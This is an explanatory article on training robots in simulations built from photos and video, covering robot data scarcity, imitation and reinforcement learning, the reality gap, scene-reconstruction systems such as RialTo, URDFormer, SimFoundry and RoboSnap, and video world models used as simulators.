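# Training robots in simulations made from photos and video: how well it works, whether it speeds up general AI progress, and what it means for safety

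## How robots learn and why they lack training data

In real-to-sim-to-real training, software turns photos or video of a real place into a simulation, a simulated robot practises a task there, and engineers then run the resulting control program on a physical robot. The method attracts interest mainly because recordings of robots doing useful things are scarce and expensive, while simulated practice costs little once someone has built the simulation.

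In August 2024 the University of Washington announced two systems of this kind. RialTo, described in Li, Torne and colleagues' *Reconciling Reality through Simulation* (2024), builds a replica of one particular room from a phone video. Chen, Walsman and colleagues' *URDFormer* (2024) produces many rougher scenes from single photos, including photos from the internet. Both address a shortage of robot training data. Companies that train language models could gather text and pictures that people had already put online, but there was no comparable record of robots at work, so roboticists had to make their data themselves. The shortage is most serious for robots in homes. Zoey Chen, who led the URDFormer work, pointed out that a factory robot can repeat one programmed motion indefinitely, whereas every home is different and keeps changing.

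### What a robot learns from

A policy is the learned program that turns what a robot senses into what it does next. The survey *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025) lists its inputs as observations of the surroundings, the robot's own state and, optionally, a description of the task. If the task is to put a mug on a shelf, the inputs are camera images, the current angles of the arm's joints, how far the gripper is open and perhaps the sentence "put the mug on the shelf". The output is target joint angles for the next fraction of a second. The arm moves, the cameras take new images and the policy runs again, until the mug is on the shelf or the attempt fails.

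A vision-language-action model is a large model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Developers often start from a model already trained on web images and text, which helps it recognise a mug and understand the instruction, but it has to learn the movements from other data. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot data, puts web data at the base of its pyramid because it is abundant and contains nothing a robot can execute.

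For a language model, a training example is a piece of text with the end hidden. The model predicts the missing part, and training adjusts the model to reduce the error. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) describes the equivalent for robots. Each example records the camera images and the robot's state at one moment, along with the action that came next. The model predicts the action from the images and the state, and training adjusts the model to bring its prediction closer to the recorded action. A ten-second recording of the mug task, sampled ten times a second, yields a hundred examples, but they all involve the same mug, the same shelf and the same way of reaching.

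A careful record, as described by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory in *Physical AI* (2026), also includes the type of robot, the goal, the moments of contact, the time between steps and the outcome. It stores the command separately from the movement the robot actually made, since motors do not follow commands perfectly. In the team's example, a photo of a drawer can help a model recognise drawers, but learning to open one takes the commands, the contacts and the resulting motion. Most of what is on the internet has only the kind of information found in the photo.

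### Copying and trial and error

Imitation learning trains a policy to copy recorded demonstrations, so nobody has to define success. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, the engineer picks a model with adjustable parameters and a loss function that measures how far the model's actions are from the expert's. Training changes the parameters to reduce the total loss over all the demonstrations. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) treats this as ordinary supervised learning. A person might guide the arm through the mug task fifty times. Given similar images, the trained policy then outputs roughly what the person did.

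The main weakness of imitation learning is covariate shift, a mismatch between the situations in the training data and those the policy later meets. For example, the gripper might close a centimetre too far to the left and tip over a mug. The demonstrator seldom tipped the mug, so the policy has few examples to copy and is more likely to make a second error than it was to make the first. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) adds that fresh camera images help only partly. The policy can detect that something has changed without having learned how to respond. Li and colleagues argue that, in practice, an imitating robot recovers from mistakes only if someone deliberately demonstrated recoveries.

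Reinforcement learning uses a reward in place of the expert. In the mug task, the reward might be 1 when the mug stands on the shelf and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes early success worth more than late success. At first the policy nearly always fails. Over many attempts, training makes the actions that led to reward more likely. Because mugs constantly tip and slip during practice, the policy can also learn ways to recover that no person showed it.

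Reinforcement learning takes many attempts. On a real robot, a person or a machine has to judge each attempt and put the mug back, and a clumsy policy can break the mug, the shelf or the robot. Li and colleagues consider reinforcement learning on real robots prohibitively slow and often unsafe. In a simulator, failed attempts do no physical damage and resets are exact, which is why roboticists so often do their trial and error there. Reinforcement learning also combines well with learning from demonstrations. RialTo, for instance, starts with a handful of human demonstrations and then uses reinforcement learning in simulation.

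### Where robot data come from

In teleoperation, a person steers a robot with hand controls, usually to record demonstrations. The controls may be a second pair of arms whose motion the robot mirrors, or a virtual-reality controller. According to Potter, the main advantage is that the data come from the robot that will use them, so they match what it can physically do. But each hour of recording requires a robot and an operator, plus a reset after every attempt. The Los Angeles Times, in *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026), profiled one operator who can spend eight hours a day pouring the same cup of coffee. Operators often cannot feel what the gripper is touching, and as Potter understands it, only a fraction of the recordings ends up being useful.

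Teleoperated data also lack variety. Ye and colleagues find that the datasets mostly cover short tasks with little contact, such as picking up an object and setting it down. Pooling data from many laboratories helps less than the size of the combined dataset suggests. Open X-Embodiment pools more than a million recordings from 22 kinds of robot and converts their actions into a common list of seven numbers. But the robots use different coordinate frames and control modes, so the same seven numbers can produce different motions on different robots, according to *Physical AI*.

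Robots can instead practise alone, which should remove the need for a human operator. Mirchandani, Belkhale and colleagues (2024) tested this in *So You Think You Can Scale Up Autonomous Robot Data Collection?* and had to keep narrowing the task. They decided laundry folding was too broad and tried folding socks. A policy trained on 250 demonstrations folded a sock about 30% of the time, and a model trained on 900 examples to detect success was still wrong in 10–20% of cases. They then switched to hanging an oven mitt on a hook. The success rate fell over several hundred attempts in a day and recovered after the mitt was left unused for some hours, apparently because handling had slowly deformed it. The mitt also got stuck or fell out of reach about once in a hundred attempts, until the team tied a string to it.

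The second half of the study used seven simpler tasks, some real and some simulated, with more than 100 hours of unattended data collection. Policies improved by about 10%. Collecting a few more human demonstrations was usually a better use of the same effort. This 2024 result covers one family of methods, in which a robot retrains on its own attempts, so it does not establish an upper limit. Some newer systems keep a person on hand to take over when the robot gets into trouble, which brings back some of the human labour.

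Video of people doing chores is far easier to get. The Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体, in *谁在赚机器人的「学费」？* (2026), described a full-time mother in her fifties who films her housework with her phone and earns about 120 yuan for six hours. EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* (2026) cited an unnamed industry expert who put filming at about 100 yuan an hour and preparation for robot training at 500 to 700. This is one person's secondhand estimate, but it is plausible that preparation costs more than filming, because the footage lacks information that robots need. A video of a hand lifting a mug contains no joint angles, motor commands or grip force. Software has to reconstruct the hand's path in three dimensions and map it onto a gripper with a different shape and reach.

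People can record demonstrations without using a robot by doing the task with a handheld, robot-style gripper that has a camera on it. One early collection has 1,400 demonstrations of arranging cups, recorded in 30 locations. This method captures the gripper's path and opening, but the path must still be converted for each robot arm, and some of it may be out of the arm's reach.

Unlike teleoperation, hand-built simulation requires almost all of its work up front. Chen and colleagues describe a graphic designer and a simulation engineer assembling each scene from stock objects and specifying how every door and drawer moves. After that, thousands of copies can run in parallel, and the software can provide the exact position of the mug and every contact force, which no camera can. The scenes tend to be few and tidy because people have to make them. Programs that generate rooms from rules give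 more variety, but Chen and colleagues argue that these programs have trouble producing the natural clutter that matters for handling objects and cannot easily reproduce a particular kitchen. The two Washington systems aim to reduce the initial work of building scenes.

Text, which developers count in tokens (words or parts of words), gives a sense of scale. The largest human-video figure below comes from an undated personal essay, *Teleoperation Data Is The Wrong Unit Of Scale for Physical AI*, and deserves less trust than the others.

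| Collection | Contents | Size | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 training set (2020) | Text | About 300 billion tokens | Potter |
| Largest current language models | Text | Tens of trillions of tokens | Potter |
| All good, accessible text (2024 estimate by Epoch AI) | Text | About 300 trillion tokens | Potter |
| DROID (2024) | Teleoperated robot arms | 76,000 recordings, 350 hours | Ye and colleagues |
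| AgiBot World Beta (2025) | Two-armed robots | 1 million recordings, 2,976 hours | Ye and colleagues |
| ABC-130K (2026) | Two-armed robots | 130,700 recordings, 3,591 hours | Ye and colleagues |
| Egocentric-100K | First-person video of factory workers | 100,000 hours | *Teleoperation Data Is The Wrong Unit Of Scale for Physical AI* |

These rows don't show the size of the shortfall directly, because there is no agreed way to convert tokens to hours. Still, when Ye and colleagues converted selected parts of six families of robot datasets to one format, they got 10,208 hours of data, some of it simulated, which is equivalent to about fourteen months of continuous recording.

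### The reality gap

Abhishek Gupta, a senior author on both Washington papers, called simulated data "cheap, but slightly wrong". Roboticists use the term "reality gap" for the differences in appearance and physics between a simulation and the real place. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) defines it in two main parts. The physics part is how far the simulator's next state departs from the true one, given situations and actions that occur in reality. The appearance part is how far the simulated sensor readings differ from the real ones in the same situations.

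A simulated mug may look wrong because its glaze reflects light too evenly, or because the simulated camera lacks a real camera's lens flare and distortion. Real depth cameras produce holes and noise at the edges of objects, which many simulators omit or replace with uniform random error. A policy trained only on clean images may misjudge where the handle is or miss the mug.

Errors in simulated physics are less visible. Simulators usually treat objects as perfectly rigid and reduce contact to a few points with a simple friction rule, so a grasp that holds in simulation can slip in reality. Mass and friction are hard to measure and do not show in a photo. For example, a full mug and an empty one can look identical from the side. RialTo assigned the same default mass and friction to every object and relied on real demonstrations to keep the policy realistic. The simulated robot also differs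 from the real one, because real motors respond late, gears have play in them, and a draining battery weakens the joints.

Reinforcement learning makes such errors more dangerous, because training rewards whatever works in the simulator. If a flaw in the contact model lets the gripper lift a mug by barely touching it, the policy may learn to lift it that way.

Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish the reality gap from the performance gap, which is the absolute difference between a policy's average total reward in simulation and in reality. One gap can be large while the other is small. A policy that grips firmly and keeps correcting its aim may do well even if the simulator's friction is badly wrong, while a tiny error can make a policy that relies on precise balance fail. A simulator therefore doesn't need to be perfect, which is unattainable anyway, but it does need to be accurate where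 the task is sensitive to errors.

### From cheap scenes to faster AI

The case that scene-generating systems matter beyond robotics rests on four claims, each building on the one before:

1. Generated scenes make robot training data cheap.
2. Skills that a policy learns in those scenes carry over to real robots.
3. Robots therefore improve faster.
4. AI in general then advances faster.

Gupta argued for the first and was hopeful about the second. Aljalbout and colleagues support the third by analogy with language and vision, where large datasets drove progress. They suggest that overcoming the reality gap might do the same for robotics. The fourth goes beyond anything in the University of Washington's announcement.

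Each link can fail separately. Scenes may be easy to generate but hard to check, because someone still has to confirm that the drawers open the right way and that objects have sensible weights and solid surfaces. Abundant, inexpensive practice may still produce policies that work only in the simulator. Even if skills carry over well, robots may improve slowly because hardware, price or reliability holds them back more than data does. The third claim could also come true without the first two, if robots learned from teleoperation and human video instead. And robots could get much better at putting mugs on shelves without that progress helping AI systems write software or prove theorems.

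## How photos and video are turned into simulated scenes

Generated scenes make robot training data cheap only if software can do most of the work that designers and simulation engineers used to do by hand. Two recent systems do nearly all of that work for a tabletop scene. *SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, June 2026) describes a system that starts from one video, and *ROBOSNAP* (Zhang, Yi and colleagues, July 2026) describes one that needs only a single photo.

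Suppose a photo shows a table with a bowl, a small cabinet with a drawer, and a mug half hidden behind a cereal box. A physics simulator needs a separate solid shape for each object, along with its position, mass and friction, and a joint that lets the drawer slide. The photo contains only coloured pixels, so neural networks trained on other pictures and objects have to supply nearly everything else.

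### Finding the objects and giving them shape

Both systems begin by using a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and produces text, to list the objects in the picture. A segmentation network, SAM 3, then produces a mask for each object, which is the set of pixels that belong to it. SimFoundry removes the objects one at a time until only the table is left. Once it has a mask for the cereal box, it deletes the box and uses an image model to fill the gap with a plausible version of what was behind it, including the hidden half of the mug. That half of the mug is made up, and Ranawaka and colleagues occasionally got duplicated or badly formed objects at this stage. The same video can also produce different scenes on different runs, because the models don't always return the same output.

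A depth network estimates the distance from the camera to the surface at each pixel. For a pixel at column u and row v with estimated depth D, the point in space is D · K⁻¹(u, v, 1), where K is a 3 × 3 matrix containing the camera's focal length and image centre. Doing this for every pixel gives a point cloud that covers only the surfaces visible in the image. Its size is uncertain, since a small mug close to the camera can look the same as a large mug farther away. The network estimates the size from patterns in its training data, and it can be wrong.

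The point cloud doesn't include the backs or undersides of objects, so both systems pass the cut-out picture of each object to a network that generates a complete textured mesh, a surface built from small triangles. These networks have learned from many 3D models, so they usually give a mug a plausible back. But if the handle points away from the camera, the mesh may not have a handle.

Each mesh has no reliable position in the scene at first, so RoboSnap fits it to the point cloud. It pairs points on the mesh with nearby points in the cloud, moves and rotates the mesh to bring the pairs closer together, and repeats. It rejects any correction that would move the object too far. It also fits a plane to the points on the tabletop and rotates the whole scene until that plane is level, which sets the direction of gravity.

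### Joints, solid shapes and weight

At this point the cabinet is a single rigid object. SimFoundry renders it from several angles, and a vision-language model identifies the parts that should move and the type of joint each one needs, such as a sliding joint for a drawer or a hinge for a door. Another network cuts the mesh into segments, usually far too many, and the vision-language model assigns each segment to a part. It then writes a short program that places the joints, for example along the left edge of a door. A simulator moves the parts and records a video, which a second vision-language model scores for realism. The process repeats until the score passes a threshold. RoboSnap uses fewer steps. It splits the mesh into parts and copies the joint settings from similar objects in an existing dataset. Neither method involves moving the parts of the real cabinet to check how they behave.

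Contact is awkward to compute with detailed meshes, so both systems also build a simpler collision shape for every object out of convex pieces, which have no dents or holes. A simulator can quickly check whether two convex pieces overlap. The pieces have to be reasonably small, because a single convex shape around a mug would fill in both the hollow and the gap inside the handle, and the simulated gripper couldn't hook a finger through the handle.

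In both systems, the vision-language model estimates mass and friction. For articulated objects, SimFoundry also gives the model the computed volume of each part, such as a drawer, so that the model can base its estimates on the part's size as well as its apparent material.

### Settling the scene under gravity

When software estimates each object's position separately, the positions rarely fit together. The bowl may hover slightly above the table, and the mug may cut into the cereal box. When two solids overlap, a physics engine pushes them apart, sometimes hard enough to throw them off the table. To avoid this, SimFoundry resets every object's speed to zero after each physics step, so overlapping objects move apart slowly. The final scene is stable, but objects may have drifted from their estimated positions.

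RoboSnap uses a more elaborate procedure. A vision-language model identifies which objects rest on or touch which others in five differently labelled copies of the photo, and a majority vote settles any disagreement. The software then alternates between two steps for up to 20 rounds. The first step moves objects to reduce overlap. It uses a signed distance function Φ, which gives the distance from any point to an object's surface and is negative inside the object. To measure how far the mug cuts into the box, the software averages max(0, −Φ) over about a thousand points on the mug, where Φ is the box's function. Points outside the box add nothing. If ten points in a thousand lie 2 mm inside it, the penalty is 0.02 mm. Other penalty terms pull a supported object down onto its support and discourage large moves away from the original estimate. The second step switches on gravity, with sideways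 motion frozen and falling speed capped at first.

Zhang and colleagues tested these steps separately on ten scenes, each containing between 2 and 15 objects. They ran each scene for three simulated seconds and counted the objects that tipped over by more than 45 degrees and those that suddenly jumped, which they recorded as collisions. The collision rate was 0.356 with physics settling alone, 0.266 with the distance step alone, and 0.026 with both. Without any refinement, 43% of objects fell over, compared with 10% under the full method and 7% with physics settling alone. With so few scenes, the gap between those last two figures amounts to a handful of objects at most. The high fall rate without refinement means that most scenes straight from the mesh generators would be useless for practice, even if they look good.

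### Adding the room by Gaussian splatting

A policy that works from camera images also needs a realistic background. Both systems can create one with Gaussian splatting, a 2023 technique that represents a scene as many soft, partly transparent blobs. Each blob has a position, a size along three axes, an orientation, an opacity and a colour that can change with the viewing direction.

To draw the scene, the software projects the blobs onto the image and blends them from front to back. If the blobs covering a pixel, from nearest to farthest, have colours c₁, c₂, c₃ and opacities α₁, α₂, α₃, the pixel's colour is c₁α₁ + c₂α₂(1 − α₁) + c₃α₃(1 − α₁)(1 − α₂), and so on. A front blob with opacity 0.8 supplies 80% of the colour, and a blob behind it with opacity 0.5 supplies half of the remaining 20%. During training, the software renders the scene from the camera position of each video frame and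 compares the result with the frame. Because every step in the calculation is differentiable, it can then adjust all the blobs to reduce the difference. The finished splat can show the room from viewpoints that aren't in the video, as long as they are not too far from those that are.

Splats can also contain floaters, stray blobs in mid-air that match the training frames but look wrong from other viewpoints. SimFoundry reduces them by also penalising differences between the splat's depth and the estimated depth. A single photo provides too little information to train a splat this way. RoboSnap instead removes the table and its contents from the photo and fills the gap. It then sends the result to a commercial model that generates a whole surrounding scene, so the parts of the room outside the photo are made up.

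A splat has no solid surface, so a simulated arm would pass through it. RoboSnap keeps the solid objects and the splat as two layers and, at each pixel, shows whichever is nearer to the camera. *Robot Learning from Any Images* (Zhao, Mao and colleagues, 2025) describes RoLA, an earlier and simpler single-photo system. RoLA keeps the original photo as the background and draws the simulated robot and objects into it, also using depth to decide what hides what. The result looks realistic, but the camera has to stay where the photo was taken. In the paper's comparison, policies trained on blended images succeeded more often than those trained on ordinary renderings in all six tasks.

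Backgrounds can take longer to reconstruct than objects. SimFoundry's automatic version erases the objects from every frame, which takes about 90 minutes on one graphics card but can run in parallel with everything else. A person can instead clear the table and film it again. Ranawaka and colleagues used ordinary mesh backgrounds for some of their robot experiments because the splats had display problems close to the camera and rendered more slowly.

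### How accurate the scenes are and what they cost

Ranawaka and colleagues measured SimFoundry's accuracy on 12 tabletop scenes made from standard household objects with known 3D models. Their main score, F1, combines the share of the reconstructed surface that lies within 1 cm of the true surface and the share of the true surface that lies within 1 cm of the reconstruction. A perfect reconstruction scores 1. They compared SimFoundry with SAM 3D, a single-image reconstruction model that RoboSnap uses as its starting point.

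| Objects hiding one another | SAM 3D | SimFoundry, automatic | SimFoundry, tuned by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | F1 0.71, position error 16 mm | F1 0.92, 6 mm | F1 0.99, 4 mm |
| Slight | F1 0.66, 18 mm | F1 0.87, 8 mm | F1 0.97, 6 mm |
| Strong | F1 0.68, 22 mm | F1 0.81, 18 mm | F1 0.93, 7 mm |

Tuning took about three minutes per object. The automatic results are good for uncluttered tables but much weaker for crowded ones. In the hardest scenes, SimFoundry's reconstructed surfaces were on average 9.1 mm from the true ones, no better than SAM 3D's 8.8 mm, and an 18 mm position error could easily make a gripper miss a mug handle. The true positions were also not entirely independent of the system, because the team obtained them with FoundationPose, which SimFoundry also uses to place objects. However, the team ran it on unobstructed views with exact 3D models.

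Zhang and colleagues checked their geometry differently. DROID's teleoperated recordings include the path a real gripper took in each scene. If the reconstruction is accurate, a simulated gripper following that path should pick up the same object and move it to the same place. Across 30 cases, this worked 73% of the time with one type of gripper and 83% with another, compared with 47% and 40% for RoLA. Roughly one replay in five still failed, but a blind replay is a demanding test because the gripper cannot correct its aim.

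SimFoundry takes roughly five minutes of computing per object, so a table with ten objects would take around 50 minutes, not counting the background. RoboSnap averaged 21.4 minutes per complete scene across 564 DROID scenes. Refining the scenes for stability took 59% of that time, most of it spent building collision shapes. Less human labour is needed than before, but a person still spent a few minutes adjusting each scene in SimFoundry's robot experiments.

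### How RialTo and URDFormer did it in 2024

With RialTo, the user walked around the scene with a phone, and a scanning app merged the views into one mesh in which table, mug and cabinet formed a continuous surface. The user then did the difficult part by hand, cutting the objects apart in a graphical editor and adding the joints. Six people, five of whom had never worked with simulators, needed an average of 14 minutes 40 seconds of active work, and 25 minutes 12 seconds in total, to scan a scene, cut out one object, add another and define one joint. A crowded table would presumably take the user longer, whereas with the 2026 systems extra objects mostly add computing time.

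A scan from many angles leaves fewer hidden surfaces to guess than a single photo does, but the benefit may be small. Zhao and colleagues compared a phone scan with RoLA's single photo on a task with a banana and a stove. Policies trained in the scanned version succeeded 75.5% of the time, and those trained in the single-photo version succeeded 72.2% of the time. The comparison covered only one task, with one simple object to grasp.

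URDFormer trained a network to add the joints automatically. The training required photos paired with full descriptions of the cabinets in them. No such collection existed, so Chen and colleagues made their own. They generated simple kitchens from rules, which gave them the exact structure of each one, and used an image generator to turn the crude renderings into realistic images. They then trained the network to recover the structure from the image. Its output is a tree, in which a wall holds a cabinet, the cabinet holds a door and the door holds a handle, with a joint type for each connection.

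The training set had about 200,000 kitchen images and 118,000 images of single objects. The image generator sometimes turned a fridge into a cabinet or changed the number of drawers, which would have made the labels wrong. For whole kitchens, the team kept only the position and attachment labels, and for single objects, they pasted generated textures onto the known parts instead of repainting the whole image.

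URDFormer found 85% of the doors, drawers and handles in internet photos of individual appliances and cabinets. It found only half of them in 54 photos of whole kitchens, and it correctly identified the type of 54% of the parts it found there. It also assembled its scenes from stock shapes stretched to fit, so a distinctive handle became a generic one. SimFoundry and RoboSnap instead chain together general-purpose models that other groups trained. Developers can replace any of these models when a better one appears, but each model also adds its own errors to the scene.

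### Digital twins and digital cousins

A digital twin copies one scene as closely as possible. A policy trained only in the twin may depend on details that are wrong, such as a mug that is a centimetre too wide, or on details that will change, such as the mug's place on the table. A digital cousin is a variation of the scene that allows the same kinds of action. Training on a twin and its cousins makes errors in any one scene matter less.

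An early method, ACDC (2024), created cousins by comparing each object in a photo with a database of 3D models and using the most similar ones, so the variety of cousins depended on the database. URDFormer kept the predicted layout of a cabinet but swapped in different doors, drawers and handles, partly to make the policy less sensitive to mistakes in the prediction.

SimFoundry generates new objects. For the mug, a vision-language model lists the parts that matter for grasping, such as the body and handle, and proposes changes to one part at a time. An image model edits the picture, and the mesh network converts the edited picture into a new 3D object. The model's instructions allow a green banana, since unripe bananas are green, but rule out a banana with a hole in it. A vision-language model also does the final plausibility check, so the process has no independent check.

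SimFoundry can also rearrange the table, for example by moving a spoon from beside a plate to on top of it, and add unrelated objects as distractions. Finally, it can propose new tasks. The vision-language model writes each goal as a condition the simulator can check, such as "tennis ball inside bowl". It proposed 13 tasks from one cluttered table, but each one was to pick up one object and put it in or on another.

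### Producing demonstrations in a finished scene

The easiest way to get demonstrations is to use a motion planner, a program that computes a collision-free path for the arm. It works well in simulation because the software has the exact position of every object. In RoboSnap, a grasping network predicts where to hold the mug, a pick-or-place template sets the arm's main positions, and the planner fills in the joint movements. The system saves only successful attempts. Zhang and colleagues also had to filter out grasps that worked in the simulator but were unlikely to work on a real arm.

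SimFoundry uses human demonstrations for longer tasks, which are harder to plan. A person performs each task about 10 to 15 times by steering the simulated robot. Software called MimicGen then cuts these recordings into segments, such as opening the drawer and grasping the marker, and splices segments from different recordings together. If the marker has moved, the software shifts the grasping segment so the gripper approaches the marker as before. In the 13-task example, MimicGen turned ten demonstrations of each task into 100. Domain randomisation then varies the materials, the camera position and, for one of the two robots, the height of the table.

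RialTo trained a policy with reinforcement learning, giving it the exact positions of objects and joints instead of images. On a drawer-opening task, this policy reached 96% success in simulation after 12 hours, while one trained on simulated vision reached 1% after 35 hours. A real robot has no access to exact positions, so RialTo then trained a second policy to reproduce the first one's actions from depth-camera data. The whole process took about two days per task.

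Reinforcement learning also exposes mistakes in the scene. Without demonstrations, the simulated robot learned to open a toaster by pushing on its underside, which worked only because someone had placed the toaster's joint slightly wrong. With fifteen demonstrations, it learned more realistic movements. This kind of error could become more common as software estimates more of the joints automatically. Motion planners and spliced recordings are less likely to exploit such errors because they do not search for whatever earns a reward.

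### Rendering demonstrations without forces

*Real2Render2Real* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) avoids inaccurate physics by generating robot demonstrations without simulating physics. It starts with a phone scan of the objects and one video of a person doing the task, such as moving a mug to a coffee maker. The scan is turned into a Gaussian splat and separated into parts, which are converted to meshes. Software then tracks how each part moves in the video. To create a new demonstration, the software places the mug somewhere else, adjusts the recorded path to run from there to the coffee maker, and calculates the joint angles that would keep the gripper attached to the mug throughout. NVIDIA's Isaac Lab simulator renders the images with forces and collisions switched off.

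The system therefore needs no mass, friction or collision shapes, and setting up a task takes about ten minutes. One graphics card produced 51 demonstrations a minute, compared with 1.7 for a person using teleoperation. RoboSnap's planner, which does check contact, makes about 10,000 demonstrations a day on eight cards of the same model, or roughly one per card per minute. The tasks differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests a single card running full physics may be slower than a human operator. However, the cards can run all night, and developers can add more of them.

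In these renderings the mug never slips, because the software always moves it with the gripper. A policy trained on them gets no examples of failed grasps or recoveries. The method cannot represent pushing, sliding or toppling, and a computed path may pass through another object on the table. Yu and colleagues limited it to rigid and jointed objects that a two-fingered gripper can hold. For those tasks, a perfect grip is often a reasonable approximation.

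### Which quantities are measured and which are guessed

The newer systems ask less of people partly because they guess more. The table shows where the main quantities come from.

| Quantity | RialTo (2024) | SimFoundry (2026) | RoboSnap (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible shape | Computed from many views | Estimated from one frame of the video | Estimated from one photo |
| Hidden surfaces | Scanned, where the phone can reach | Generated | Generated |
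| Joints | Placed by a person | Proposed by a vision-language model | Copied from similar objects |
| Mass and friction | One default for all objects | Guessed by a vision-language model | Guessed by a vision-language model |

The only true measurements in a single ordinary photo are the pixel colours. A stereo or depth camera adds measured distances, and calibration can supply the robot's position relative to the camera. RialTo notes that finding the real mass and friction of objects takes considerable interaction with them, which would mean lifting and pushing them. A vision-language model's guess is probably better than using the same default values for every object, since it can at least make a cast-iron pot heavier than a plastic cup. But the reconstruction scores cover only shape and position, so a bad guess about mass or friction would not lower them.

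How much exact physical values matter depends on the task. RialTo's developers considered them unnecessary for its tasks, which involved slow movements. Throwing a mug or sliding it across the table to a particular spot would depend on those values directly.

### What these systems cannot rebuild well

RoboSnap does not handle cloth, liquids or granular materials such as rice, and the other systems also work with rigid objects or rigid parts connected by joints. Materials that change shape are harder to describe. Six numbers specify a mug's position and orientation, but a towel can fold at any point, so describing it takes the positions of hundreds or thousands of points. Its motion also depends on its stretchiness, bending stiffness and friction against itself. A photo of a folded towel doesn't show these properties or the hidden layers. Researchers have built simulated copies of some deformable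 objects, but the two 2026 pipelines do not include them. These limits exclude laundry, most food preparation and much cleaning, which are among the chores people most want a home robot to do.

Some rigid objects are also hard to reconstruct. SimFoundry's default mesh generator does not support transparency, although an alternative does, and shiny or featureless surfaces can make Real2Render2Real's tracking fail. A photo of a closed drawer does not show what is inside. SimFoundry also assumes that everything rests on one flat surface, so it cannot yet handle a bookshelf or a full dishwasher.

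Better cameras would help with glass and hidden surfaces, but not much with towels or soup, because the simulator needs laws and material properties that nobody has measured. Neural networks that predict video instead of computing forces do not need those properties specified, because they learn from footage how cloth and water move.

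## Video-generating models used as simulators

A world model is a neural network that predicts, often as video, what a robot's cameras will show after the robot acts. It can replace a physics simulator because a policy in training needs only new images in response to its actions, and either one can produce them. The network learns from footage how towels fold and mugs tip, though it may get some of this wrong.

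### From predicting video to simulating actions

The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) expresses the prediction as p(vₜ₊₁ … vₜ₊ₕ | oₜ, aₜ … aₜ₊ₕ₋₁, l). This is the probability of the next h video frames v, given the current observation o, the next h actions a and, optionally, an instruction l in words. Suppose the camera shows an open gripper around a mug. If the actions are to close the gripper and raise the arm, the predicted frames should show the mug rising. If the action is only to raise the arm, they should show the mug staying on the table. The calculation includes no equations for gravity or friction.

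Most current video generators are diffusion models. *Robotic Video World Models* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2026), another survey, describes how they work. During training, software adds random noise ε to real clips, and the network learns to predict that noise by minimising the average of ‖ε − ε̂‖², where ε̂ is its prediction. To make a new clip, the network starts with pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided by the frames and text in its input.

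A model trained this way on web video can continue a clip plausibly, but that isn't enough for simulating a robot. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026), for example, generates up to a minute of video that follows a chosen camera path and stays consistent in three dimensions. This lets a user look at a mug from behind, but a robot simulator has to predict what happens when the robot pushes the mug. Hou and colleagues argue that a realistic prediction has little value for control if it doesn't follow from the robot's action.

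Many developers therefore continue the training on robot recordings, which pair each frame with a command. Others skip the web video and train a new model directly on such recordings. *Hybrid Particle-Voxel Dynamics for Multimodal 3D World Simulation* (2026) describes a model of this second type, the 3D World Simulator. It combines views from several depth cameras into a cloud of coloured points and compresses the cloud into a coarse grid, with eight numbers in each cell. A small network turns the gripper's commanded position and opening into a list of numbers, which feeds into the layers of the main network. The main network predicts the next grid from the last five grids and the command. A decoder then converts that grid back into points and soft blobs, like those in Gaussian splatting, so the software can draw the scene from any angle.

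### Inferring actions from video that records none

Neither web video nor generated video contains motor commands. Developers have two main ways to add them, and Jang, Ye and colleagues (2025) tried both in *DreamGen*.

An inverse dynamics model takes two frames and predicts the actions that would lead from the first to the second. It learns from ordinary teleoperated recordings, which include the robot's actions. It can then label a generated video by estimating a short run of actions at each position in the video. It needs recordings from the same type of robot, but the actions it predicts can control that robot directly.

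Latent actions can be learned from video without recorded commands. One network compresses the difference between the current frame and the frame a second later into a short code, and another is trained to rebuild the later frame from the current one and the code. Since the code is too small to hold a whole picture, it mostly describes what moved. The same code can describe a human hand moving left and a gripper moving left, which makes human video usable for training. However, the code isn't a motor command, so some robot data is still needed to connect the two.

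In Jang and colleagues' simulated kitchen tests, the two methods improved policies by similar amounts. The team mostly used inverse dynamics because it let them train a policy on generated videos alone.

### Why errors grow over long predictions

To simulate more than a moment, a world model has to use its own output as its next input. If it moves a mug 1 mm too far to the left at every step, the mug will be 20 cm out of place after 200 steps. In practice errors can grow faster than that, because a slightly blurred or bent mug is unlike anything in the training footage and makes the next prediction worse. *PrimeSim* (2026), which presents a world model for several kinds of robot, attributes the problem to the fact that conventional video generators learn from real frames, while a simulator has to continue from its own imperfect ones. A policy that copies demonstrations has the same problem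 after its first mistake.

The 3D World Simulator reduced this mismatch in two ways. It added random noise to the past grids during training, so that the network learned to predict from flawed inputs. It also trained the network to predict several steps in a row from its own output, starting with short runs and gradually lengthening them. The loss was (1/K) Σ γᵏ⁻¹ ‖ẑₜ₊ₖ − zₜ₊ₖ‖², summed over steps k = 1 to K, where ẑ is the predicted grid, z is the true one and γ is 0.95. An error at the tenth step therefore counts about 63% as much as one at the first.

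Researchers tested the 3D World Simulator on six two-armed tasks, including folding cloth, threading a rope and fitting a plug into a socket. The model received the recorded actions but no new camera images for 200 steps. On average, its predicted points were about a quarter closer to the true ones than those of the best of six competing models. Some competitors worked in flat video, and their predictions for different cameras became inconsistent. Others tracked points in three dimensions and did worst where one object hid another. Errors still accumulate in the 3D World Simulator, but slowly enough for it to simulate a short tabletop task.

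### Generating demonstrations

DreamGen uses a world model to produce training examples. Jang and colleagues began with 2,884 recordings of a teleoperated Fourier GR1 humanoid picking things up and putting them down in one laboratory. They fine-tuned a general video generator on these recordings, gave it a photo of a new situation and an instruction such as "pour water", and had it generate videos of the robot doing the task. An inverse dynamics model then inferred the robot's actions from the videos.

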